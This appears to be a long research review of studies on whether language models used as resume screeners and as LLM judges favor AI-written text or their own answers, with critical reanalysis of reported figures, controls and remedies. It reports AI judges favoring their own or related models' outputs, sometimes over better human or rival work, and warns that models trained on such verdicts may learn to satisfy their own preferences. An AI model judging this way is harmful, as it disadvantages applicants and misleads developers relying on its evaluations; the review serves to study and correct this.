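The widely quoted "67% to 82%" is the range of leads for the top six models. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, a news item from the University of Maryland, presents it as how often the models chose their own resumes, but they did so 83% to 91% of the time. The published figure has also changed between versions. Xu and colleagues gave 68% to 92% in an October 2025 conference abstract, while Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes an abstract with 68% to 88%.

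Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to prose that resembles their own. The smallest models may also just be poor judges. In the regression for Llama 3.2 1B, authorship, style and overlap explain almost none of the model's choices, and a model that chooses nearly at random can't show a preference.

The revision test is better evidence about style because the facts in the two summaries should be the same. GPT-4o's lead fell from 82 to 49 points, which suggests that it preferred its first summaries partly for the facts they included. GPT-4-turbo's lead hardly changed. Even the model with the smallest lead among the six stronger models, 47 points, chose its own polished version about three times as often as the original.

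### Self-preference or a shared preference

Xu and colleagues call these leads self-preference, but each model compared the human-written summaries only with its own. GPT-4o might have favored Llama's summaries over the human ones just as strongly.

In a second test, three of the models chose between their own summaries and those of another model. The leads below are again measured after the controls, and a negative lead means that the judge preferred the other model's text.

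| Judge | Other writer | Lead of own summary | Lead of own revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 12 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | −21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 16 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | −25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | −3 | 33 |

These leads are far smaller than those over human text, and a ranking of writers shared by the models explains several of them better than self-preference does. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both preferred DeepSeek's summaries. In the revision test, all three models, including GPT-4o itself, ranked GPT-4o's text below the alternative.

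Averaging the two leads within each pair of models roughly cancels any general advantage of one writer, because that advantage raises one lead and lowers the other. The averages are −3, 9 and 1 points for the new summaries and 1, 7 and 4 points for the revisions. Before the controls, the averages are more mixed. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to Llama's by 69 points, while Llama preferred DeepSeek's by only 7, so their average is 31 points. But Llama chose its own summaries about as often as those of either rival. If it could hardly tell the summaries apart, the average would be positive even though neither model favored its own text.

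Three models are too few to rule out self-preference, and DeepSeek-V3 may favor its own text. Still, most of AI text's lead over human text probably reflects a preference the models share, either for AI text or for some merit in it. Żatuchin reanalyzed the product, paper and film choices and also found little sign that models strongly favor their own text over other models' text.

### How well the controls capture quality

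Word counts and pronouns measure style better than quality. A summary can have the right length and a confident tone and still contain nothing useful to a recruiter. The overlap scores should capture some of the extra facts in AI summaries, but they don't distinguish a relevant degree from an irrelevant hobby. If a model favors AI text because of its tone and long words, controlling for those features also removes part of the preference that the study set out to measure.

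When the uncontrolled lead is very large, the regression also has very few cases in which the human text won from which to estimate how the model would choose between equally matched texts. At the largest lead, 98 points, the human summary won only about 22 of 2,245 pairs.

Xu and colleagues therefore also recruited 18 annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three annotators judged each of six kinds of comparison. Each judged 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The researchers then calculated how often the model chose its own summary when the annotators preferred it, and how often it chose the human summary when they preferred that one. The bias is the first rate minus the second. If a model agreed with the annotators in 95% of the first group and 15% of the second, the bias would be 80 percentage points.

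GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where the annotators preferred the applicant's. This is the study's best evidence that the models and people judge differently. However, the annotators could open the full resume and were asked which summary represented it better, while the models saw only the summaries and were asked to name the stronger candidate. These differences may explain some of the disagreement. The sample is also small. In the comparison of Llama's text with GPT-4o's, the estimated bias was 13 points, with a 95% interval from −22 to 47.

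Human employers may also favor polished resumes. Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, who found that algorithmic writing assistance improved job seekers' resumes and increased hiring. That assistance was not necessarily a full rewrite by a language model, but given this result, we can't safely assume that human recruiters would choose original and polished resumes equally often.

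### From pairs to a shortlist

Xu and colleagues simulated 30 shortlists for each of the 24 occupations to estimate the effect on interviews. In each simulation, they entered five candidates twice, once with the original summary and once with a summary written by the judging model. The model then chose four of the ten entries. If it had no preference, the shortlists would contain an average of two entries of each kind.

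Xu and colleagues report that candidates who used the judging model were "23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted", with the largest gaps in business occupations such as sales and accounting. This wording understates the effect. "60% more likely" would ordinarily mean that the model shortlisted 1.6 AI entries for every human one, but the axis in the paper's appendix is labeled "AI% − Human%", so the figures are differences in percentage points. If the percentages are shares of the four slots, the AI versions took about 62% to 80% of them, or 2.5 to 3.2 slots, and at the upper end an AI entry was four times as likely to succeed as a human one. If they are instead the shares of each group's five entries that the model selected, the AI versions took about 64% to 88% of the slots.

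The simulation is nevertheless weak evidence of how many applicants would lose an interview in practice. The model again saw only the summaries, and it had to choose the best fit for "the role" without a description of the job. Each candidate's summary also competed against a differently worded version of itself. Among real applicants, many of these choices would depend on differences in experience instead of wording.

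### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues first tried telling the model to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the resumes and to judge only the quality of the content. They then tried a majority vote between the original model and the two small Llama models, which had little or no preference for their own text. The last column below, which is not from the paper, gives the lead that would remain if the small models voted at random.

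| Judging model | Original lead | With the instruction | With the vote | Two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 | 36 |

The instruction worked well for Llama, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 still had leads of about 60 points. Xu and colleagues designed both remedies on the theory that models favor text they recognize as their own, but a smaller lead after the instruction does not confirm that recognition causes the preference.

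The vote produced a larger reduction, though much of it may be noise. Two voters choosing at random would both disagree with the main model a quarter of the time and overrule it, which would halve any lead. They would overrule it just as often when it had correctly picked the better candidate. Before adopting the vote, an employer would need to know how much it reduces accuracy, which requires testing it on pairs in which one candidate really is stronger.

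### Complete applications and newer models

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the judging model also sees the candidate's CV. Eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs. Nine of them then scored the applications from 1 to 10 based on the letter alone, the CV alone, or both.

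When the screening model saw only the letter, letters written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those by the small Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, at 0.53 below. When it also saw the CV, the largest average advantage for any writer was 0.12 points. By comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points on their CVs alone. The wording of an application therefore matters much less when the model can see the candidate's qualifications, which is a good reason to expect smaller effects in practice than in tests that show only summaries.

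The models also agreed on much of the ranking when they saw only letters. Pagan and colleagues report that self-preference became more noticeable once they added the CV, with DeepSeek V4 Flash scoring its own letters 0.22 points above average, GPT-5-mini 0.19 and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.14. But the panel as a whole also scored these three models' letters above average. Subtracting the panel's average advantage for each model leaves about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02 points, so most of the apparent self-preference of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash reflects the high scores their letters received across the panel.

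Small differences in score can still change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked the 50 candidates for each job by CV, gave the top 25 candidates letters written by one model and the bottom 25 letters written by another, and counted how many of the top 25 lost their places. About two lost their places when both groups used the same writer, and the worst combination of different writers displaced 1.8 more. The scenario is deliberately extreme, because all the strong candidates use a weak writing model and all their weaker rivals use a good one. But two of the nine judges displaced as many as 3.2 strong candidates in particular combinations. Adding the CV also made DeepSeek V3.2's rankings depend more on which model wrote the letter.

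Measurable features of the text explained most of the writers' popularity. Letters that closely matched the job advertisement did best, followed by letters that were easier to read. Both features could be signs of a good application, so the ranking does not prove that the judges were wrong. The experiment included no human letters, so it cannot show a preference for AI text over human text. Pagan and colleagues argue that applicants who avoid AI would suffer a larger disadvantage than the one measured in the experiment. They base this on Xu's and Laurito's results, which come from short texts in isolation. But they also found that the CV greatly reduces the effect, which makes their argument less certain.

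Two other recent tests also can't show whether models favor AI-written resumes. For *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built complete resumes for 186 real job descriptions and added or removed relevant qualifications, so that one candidate in each pair was clearly better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs. When two candidates had the same qualifications, models often chose one when they should have abstained. A preference for AI prose could have its greatest effect in such cases, but the test can't detect it because AI models wrote all the resumes. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) has the same limit, since its 210 resumes all derive from texts by GPT-5.6.

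In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) presented the same qualifications with different wording, structure and polish, and excluded any version that changed the underlying evidence. Across six setups with open models, models that could identify stronger candidates did not always make stable decisions when only the presentation changed. This suggests that wording can matter even when the facts are equal, but it does not show that models prefer AI wording.

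*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of demographic bias, notes that a choice between two applicants may not represent hiring systems that assess each person in a large pool separately. A slight preference can decide a choice between two applicants, but when each applicant is scored separately, it matters only if it moves someone across the cut-off.

None of these tests followed real applicants through a hiring process, where a recruiter may review the model's choices but may not correct its bias. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and Caliskan on demographic bias, in which people working with biased hiring systems mirrored the systems' biases up to 90% of the time. Recruiters would have even less chance of noticing a bias toward AI prose, since they usually don't know whether a person or a model wrote an application.

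### Could one style of resume become locked in?

Xu and colleagues warn of a "lock-in" effect. If screening models favor their own style, applicants have a reason to adopt it, and the dominant model's style could become standard after several rounds of hiring. Their simulation covers only one round, so it shows the incentive but not the convergence. Whether small advantages build up depends on how selection repeats, which would have to be modeled separately.

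Applications seem likely to become somewhat more alike. Pagan and colleagues cite work by Awasthi and colleagues in which feedback from a language model made application materials more similar. It is less clear that applications would converge on the style of one AI company's models. If screening models share a preference for AI text, applicants can satisfy it with any of several writing tools. The preferred writer can also change with the documents the judge receives. In Pagan's test, GPT-4o-mini was nearly the most popular writer when judges received only the letters, but it fell slightly below average when they also received the CV. An employer that changes its screening model or the documents it uploads could therefore undo an advantage applicants had learned to exploit.

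Unequal access to good tools could matter more than which brand of model applicants use. Pagan and colleagues found that letters written by two small models that run on a laptop did consistently worse than most others. They treat these models as the option for applicants who cannot pay, although many such applicants could use the free version of a commercial chatbot.

If every applicant used AI to write their resume, AI-written resumes would lose their advantage because there would be hardly any human-written ones left to compete with. Employers could still be worse off, for reasons that don't depend on the screening model preferring AI text. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of the hiring site Freelancer.com in which Galdin and Silbert found that widespread AI use made written applications much less informative and led to high-ability workers being hired 19% less often. In another study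 they cite, Wiles and Horton gave both employers and job seekers generative AI, which increased the number of applications without producing better matches.

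## Tests of whether LLM judges favor their own answers

In most shopping and hiring experiments, a model chooses between human and AI text. LLM judges usually compare answers from several language models, which may include the judge itself. Tests of these judges therefore reveal little about whether models prefer AI text to human text, but they provide most of the evidence on self-preference.

A judge receives a question, one or more answers and an instruction on what to assess. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers. In direct assessment, it scores a single answer, for example from 1 to 10. In rubric-based evaluation, it checks the answer against a list of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer avoids commas. Researchers can take the verdict from the judge's written reply or from the probabilities it assigns to the possible replies. If the model gives the letter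 A a probability of 0.6 and the letter B 0.2, its preference for A is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

Even slight favoritism in these verdicts can change how models rank. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a leaderboard that ranks models by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that neighboring models in its top ten differed by a median of only 1.09 percentage points. Favoritism can also distort training, because developers can reward a model for answers that a judge prefers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) warn that a model trained on its own verdicts may learn to satisfy its own preferences instead of getting better at the task.

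### Early explanations: recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarized news articles from two collections. Each model then compared pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and judged separately which was better and which it had written. The models tended to rate their own summaries as better, and this preference was strongest over human-written ones. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

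The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to pick out their own summaries. Their accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose with it. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or the number of vowels, showed the same relationship between accuracy and preference. Better summaries don't explain the increase, since the judges slightly preferred the ones written before the training.

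This fits the idea that recognition causes self-preference, but the training may have produced the link. The models learned to pick their own summary from each pair, and they may have kept doing so when asked which summary was better. Training on vowel counts can't rule this out, because it never rewarded a model for choosing its own text. Panickssery and colleagues also say that the correlation does not prove causation.

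Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity as the cause. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Like Xu and colleagues' later study of resumes, they measured bias by comparing how often a judge agrees with people when they prefer its answer and when they prefer the other. GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer (94%), but in only 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other (42%). This 52-point difference was the largest among eight models.

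However, people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. A different model that chose GPT-4's answer 88% of the time, regardless of how people voted on each pair, would show a "bias" of 88 − 12 = 76 points. The 52 points therefore can't be attributed to self-preference without calculating the same score for other judges.

Wataoka and colleagues tested the role of familiarity by grouping pairs of answers by how much they differed in perplexity. Most of the open models they tested chose the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more often than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, most of these models treated their own answers much like anyone else's. This suggests that predictability matters more than authorship, but the researchers could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the largest measured bias.

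### When the judge's answer is correct

A model that answers better than its rivals should prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used tasks with checkable answers: math problems, factual multiple-choice questions, and programming tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders and with ties allowed. To check whether a preference was justified, the researchers looked at cases in which exactly one of the two answers was correct.

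Models that solved more problems also preferred their own answers more often, and this preference was mostly justified. When the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer on math problems, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time, compared with 95% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On facts and code, the figures for these two models were between 81% and 89%.

When Qwen's own math answer was wrong and the other was correct, however, it chose its own 86% of the time. Both results can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong when the other answer is right. Suppose that, in 1,000 cases with exactly one correct answer, Qwen is right in 960 and wrong in 40. If it chooses its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the 40, then 960 of those 994 choices, or 97%, are justified.

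When a model judge picks its own wrong answer, Chen and colleagues call it harmful self-preference. The verdict is wrong, but the mistake might have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. A model that misunderstands a problem while solving it may misunderstand it again while grading, just as a student who believes the answer to a test question is B will mark B as correct on anyone's paper.

### Another model's wrong answer as a control

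Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this possibility directly. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly or less well than a rival, kept the better answer in place, and replaced the judge's answer with a similarly inferior one from another model. The excess is then

P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer)

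If the question merely confuses the judge, the two probabilities should be about equal. The researchers applied the control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the results stayed statistically significant.

The table gives a selection. Its rates are average vote probabilities, so they differ from the verdict counts that Chen's team reported.

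| Judge | Task | Votes for own inferior answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Math | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Math | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Facts | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Facts | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | Facts | 43.2% | 0.9 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

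Judges vary widely around the average. Many show no excess, while the largest Qwen model keeps about a third of its measured bias. Its result for math is based on only 20 wrong answers, but its result for facts is based on 50 and is almost the same. Self-preference also grew with size when Qwen models judged how well answers followed instructions. The excess was close to zero for models of up to 3 billion parameters, 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes as judges but be more likely to favor their own answers when those answers are wrong.

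In the news summary tests, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's inferior summary. This is a problem for the recognition theory because the same kind of test first supported it. However, the result depends on GPT-5's ratings of which summaries were inferior, and on only 59 and 104 cases.

One weakness of the control is that two wrong answers may be wrong in different ways, and the judge may be more likely to accept its own mistake. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and found similar but less precise results. This matching is much harder for summaries and other open-ended tasks, where an answer can be inferior in many ways.

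### Answers of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

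The researchers showed each model its own answer and an equal one in both orders, and counted how often it chose its own both times. As a baseline, they did the same with pairs of equal answers by two other models, counting how often the judge chose the one designated as the target both times.

| Judge | Chose own answer | Chose the target in the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 30.7 points |
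| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | 22.6 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | 3.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favored their own answers, nine favored those of others, and three had values close to zero. A value near zero doesn't always mean that the judge was fair. Llama 3.2 3B almost never chose the same answer when the order of the two answers was reversed, so it could hardly have shown a preference.

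Yang and colleagues overstate what the baseline does when they say that it removes general preferences for a style. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict was stable. This corrects for position bias, but not for how attractive a particular model's answers are to every judge, which is the term *a*(*i*) in Żatuchin's equation. For example, LongCat may write in a way that most models like, and Claude in a way that most models, including Claude, like less. To isolate self-preference, one would also need to know how the other 19 judges decided the same pairs.

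The match in quality is also rough. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by a median of 0.38 points when they scored the same answer, more than the 0.25-point cutoff between "equal" and "unequal". The study is good evidence that judges do not always choose their own answers over comparable ones, but its figures for individual models mix self-preference with the general appeal of each model's writing.

### Judging by a list of criteria

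Vague instructions such as "choose the better answer" leave room for taste, so Pombal and colleagues tested whether self-preference persists when a program can check the criteria. Some criteria were formatting instructions, and others were tests that a piece of code had to pass. For each judge, they measured how often it marked failed criteria as met, then divided this error rate for its own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

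They also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. Many of the criteria are subjective and no program can check them, so the reference was the majority verdict of five judges.

| Judge | Formatting instructions | Code | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
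| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Only two of the twelve judges tested, Qwen 3 235B and Gemma 3 27B, have ratios clearly above 1 for formatting. GPT-5's ratio is 1.47, but its 95% interval includes 1, running from 0.48 to 2.53. The ratios for code are mostly higher, and GPT-5's is very large.

GPT-5 could have a ratio of 20 and still reject most of its own faulty code. It judged 97% of the code criteria correctly, so its error rates must be low overall. If it wrongly passed 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own, the ratio would be 20. GPT-5's own failures are probably also harder to spot, because GPT-5 didn't notice them while writing the code. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but these ratios pool all of each writer's failures, whereas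 Roytburg's control pairs them question by question.

On the medical conversations, self-preference shifted a model's overall score by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Criteria about communication and referral to emergency care produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, as did criteria that deduct points for a fault.

On the formatting task, self-preference was considerably stronger in pairwise comparison than with rubrics or direct scores, although this comparison excluded GPT-5 and the Claude models because of the cost. Placing two answers side by side may make differences in style more noticeable.

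### The same medical answers before eight judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects in current models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, with the answers unlabeled and presented in random order.

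For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the seven outside judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote the answer. Because only the judge changes, this removes the effect of a model's writing being generally appealing, which Yang's baseline does not remove. The first two columns of ranks below are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Rank from its own judge | Average rank from the others | Places gained |
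|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Each place gained means beating one more of the seven rivals, so 1.22 places correspond to about 17 percentage points in pairwise comparisons. The own-model premium in the product choices was only 1.3 points, perhaps because all the writers there worked from the same list of features. Answers to a medical question can differ in what they recommend, how cautious they are and what evidence they mention, which leaves more room for a model's judging standards to match its writing habits.

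The gains are hard to compare between models. Other judges already placed Claude Opus 5 second on average, so it could gain only about one place, and it gained almost that much. GPT-5.6 Sol started in the middle of the list, so it could gain more places.

On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, yet it ranked them more than two places higher. Using raw scores instead of ranks would therefore have given a different result, because a strict judge can give its own answers low scores and still rank them above everyone else's.

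The average gain was 1.26 places when the judges received no list of criteria, and it was positive in all 30 medical specialties. In a second test, the models played physicians in conversations with a simulated patient. The gain was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and showed no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

These figures show that each model disagrees with the others about its own answers, but not which side is wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their blind review by physicians. If physicians agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about its answers, the seven outside judges would have misjudged them.

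Another recent study, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), found much less self-preference. It examined automated explanations of how neural networks work inside, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 both scoring the output of four models. GPT-5.4 rated its own model's descriptions 0.12 points lower than Gemini's, and the Gemini judge rated them 0.09 points lower. On accuracy, each judge scored its own model slightly higher than the other judge did, but this didn't change the ranking. Two judges are too few to say much about models in general, but self-preference clearly varies with the task.

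### Favor toward related models

A judge may also favor models from its own family, which often share training data and methods. Awuni and colleagues tested this with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), each with a larger and a smaller member. No judge assessed its own text. The four judges each compared all six pairings of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

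Comparing different judges' support for the same family keeps differences in answer quality from being mistaken for bias. Those differences distort comparisons between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62% support and the other families 46% on average, a gap of 16 points that makes it look very biased, but Qwen's answers were the strongest in the test. The Yi judge looks neutral, with a gap of −0.4 points, but Yi's answers were the weakest.

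| Family of the answers | Support from the same-family judge | Average support from the other judges | Same-family lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

All four lifts are statistically significant, and they average 6.7 points. Controlling for two human annotators' judgments on a subset of the pairs left the effect practically unchanged, although the annotators agreed on only about two thirds of the items.

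The true preference may be stronger than these figures suggest. In 55% of the pairs, the judge named a different winner when the order changed, and the researchers counted those pairs as ties. If order alone decided those pairs, the average lift in the remaining ones would be about 15 points. As with the product choices, this adjustment is probably an overcorrection.

In the medical test, judges also ranked the two answers from their own company's models an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. That average includes each judge's own answer, and with only two models per company, Ansari and colleagues could not separate favor toward the company's other model from favor toward the judge's own answer.

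Models can also be related through training data. Developers often train a smaller "student" model on text written by a larger model. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favored students trained on the judges' own output. The effect was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question, and it was hard to detect in subjective tasks. A student trained on GPT-4's answers could do well on a leaderboard judged by GPT-4 partly because it has learned GPT-4's style. Such links are easy to miss because the student may have a different name and come from a different company.

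### Why judges favor their own text

Recognition looks like the weakest of the proposed causes, although some evidence supports it. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to identify its own output. But that ability is unreliable. When GPT-4 was shown one summary at a time, it usually answered that it had not written it, even when it had. Panickssery and colleagues cite another test, on short fables, in which GPT-4 identified its own text less than half the time. *Know Thyself?* (2025) refers in its subtitle to an "incapability" of AI self-recognition. In the medical test, telling the judges who had written each answer slightly weakened their preference, which is the opposite of what one would expect if recognizing their own work caused it.

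Familiarity has better support. In the family test, text from a judge's own family was much more predictable to it, with a perplexity of about 2, against 4 for text from other families. With the other controls in place, the odds that a judge chose an answer were about 35% higher if the answer came from its own family. Controlling for predictability as well lowered this to 12%, a 61% reduction on the logarithmic scale of the analysis. Awuni and colleagues rightly do not call predictability the cause, because text from a related model is also similar in other ways that could influence the judge, such as its arguments and its choice of facts.

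A model may also apply the same standards when it writes and when it judges. If its standards for a medical answer include warnings, it will put them in its own answers and rate answers without them lower. This could produce the pattern in the medical results even if the model neither recognizes its own answers nor prefers predictable words. It would also explain why a list of criteria made so little difference there, since a criterion such as "clinical utility" leaves each judge to decide what is useful. A preference for long answers is a less convincing example. The judges ranked longer answers higher, but in the question-and-answer test they favored their own answers less when those answers were longer than usual.

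Rewriting both answers into one style, without changing their content, could help separate these causes, because any preference that remained would come from the choice of facts and recommendations rather than the wording. Existing evidence suggests that a full rewrite would shrink the preference, but gives no reliable estimate of how much. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures self-preference against the verdicts of three outside models, found that answer style influences the bias and that changing the style can help reduce it. *Style, Not Self* traced much of an apparent self-preference in code comparisons to documentation.

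Mahbub and Feng tried a partial version by replacing words with synonyms and paraphrasing answers to reading questions. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to this set-up, two of the three judges voted for their own wrong answers 6.5 and 7.6 points less often than for other models' wrong answers. The third voted for its own 6.5 points more often. If a judge has no self-preference to begin with, paraphrasing may still change its verdicts, for instance by making an answer less clear.

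### What reduces the effect

Having a judge reason step by step before its verdict has not consistently reduced self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, especially when the judges were models trained for long reasoning. With the stricter control, however, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference in Qwen models appeared to increase. In Pombal's test, more reasoning did not reduce self-preference on formatting instructions.

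Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced their measure of bias by 31.5% on average. That measure also includes the general appeal of a model's writing, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from weaker self-preference.

A panel of judges from different families is a more direct remedy, because each judge's favoritism toward its own model affects only part of the result. In Pombal's test, a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and was at least as accurate as the individual judges. The choice of judges matters, since other combinations in Awuni's test changed 18.5% of the pairwise results compared with a panel that gave all four families equal weight. Leaving out judges related to a candidate would help further,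 where developers disclose what they trained their models on.

A panel cannot correct a preference that all its members share. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which LLM judges favored AI-written clinical answers over human ones, mainly because of the AI answers' length and language. Long answers still received high scores when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Judges from four companies could outvote one another's self-preference and still agree in overrating long answers.

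## Experiments that tell the model who wrote the text

Most of the experiments so far hid the author's identity from the judge, so they can show whether a model prefers the wording itself. In practice, a model may also be told where a text came from, for example when a writing contest asks entrants to declare their use of AI.

True labels show how disclosure changes the outcome. But if a judge rejects a text labelled as AI-written, the reason could be the prose or the label. Researchers can separate the two by also swapping the labels on the AI and human texts. The words stay the same, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the labels.

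### One bus story in thirty styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, including a sonnet, a dream and a Cockney monologue. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation. They gave GPT-4 the plainest version with a short instruction such as "Rewrite the story as a sonnet." They removed remarks such as "Here is the rewritten version" from its responses and otherwise left them unchanged.

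The judges read a description of the style and chose which of the two passages captured it better. This is a narrower question than which passage is better written. The human judges were 556 people recruited through Prolific, most of them regular readers of fiction. Each person judged five pairs under one labelling condition, and the instructions in the blind condition never mentioned AI. Thirteen models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, judged the same pairs three times each. GPT-4 was not among them, so no model judged its own text.

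The original labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI passage. The last column is the share under false labels minus the share under true labels.

| Judges and labels | Blind | True labels | False labels | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original labels | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
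| Models, original labels | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| Models, "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| Models, "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |

Both people and models favored the passage labeled as human-written, and the labels shifted the models' choices 2.5 times as much as people's. As odds ratios, the shifts were 4.2 for models and 1.75 for people. Compared with the blind condition, true labels lowered the models' preference for the AI passage by 19.6 points, and false labels raised it by 14.7. Because both labels changed at once, the experiment can't show whether the models reward human authorship or penalize AI authorship.

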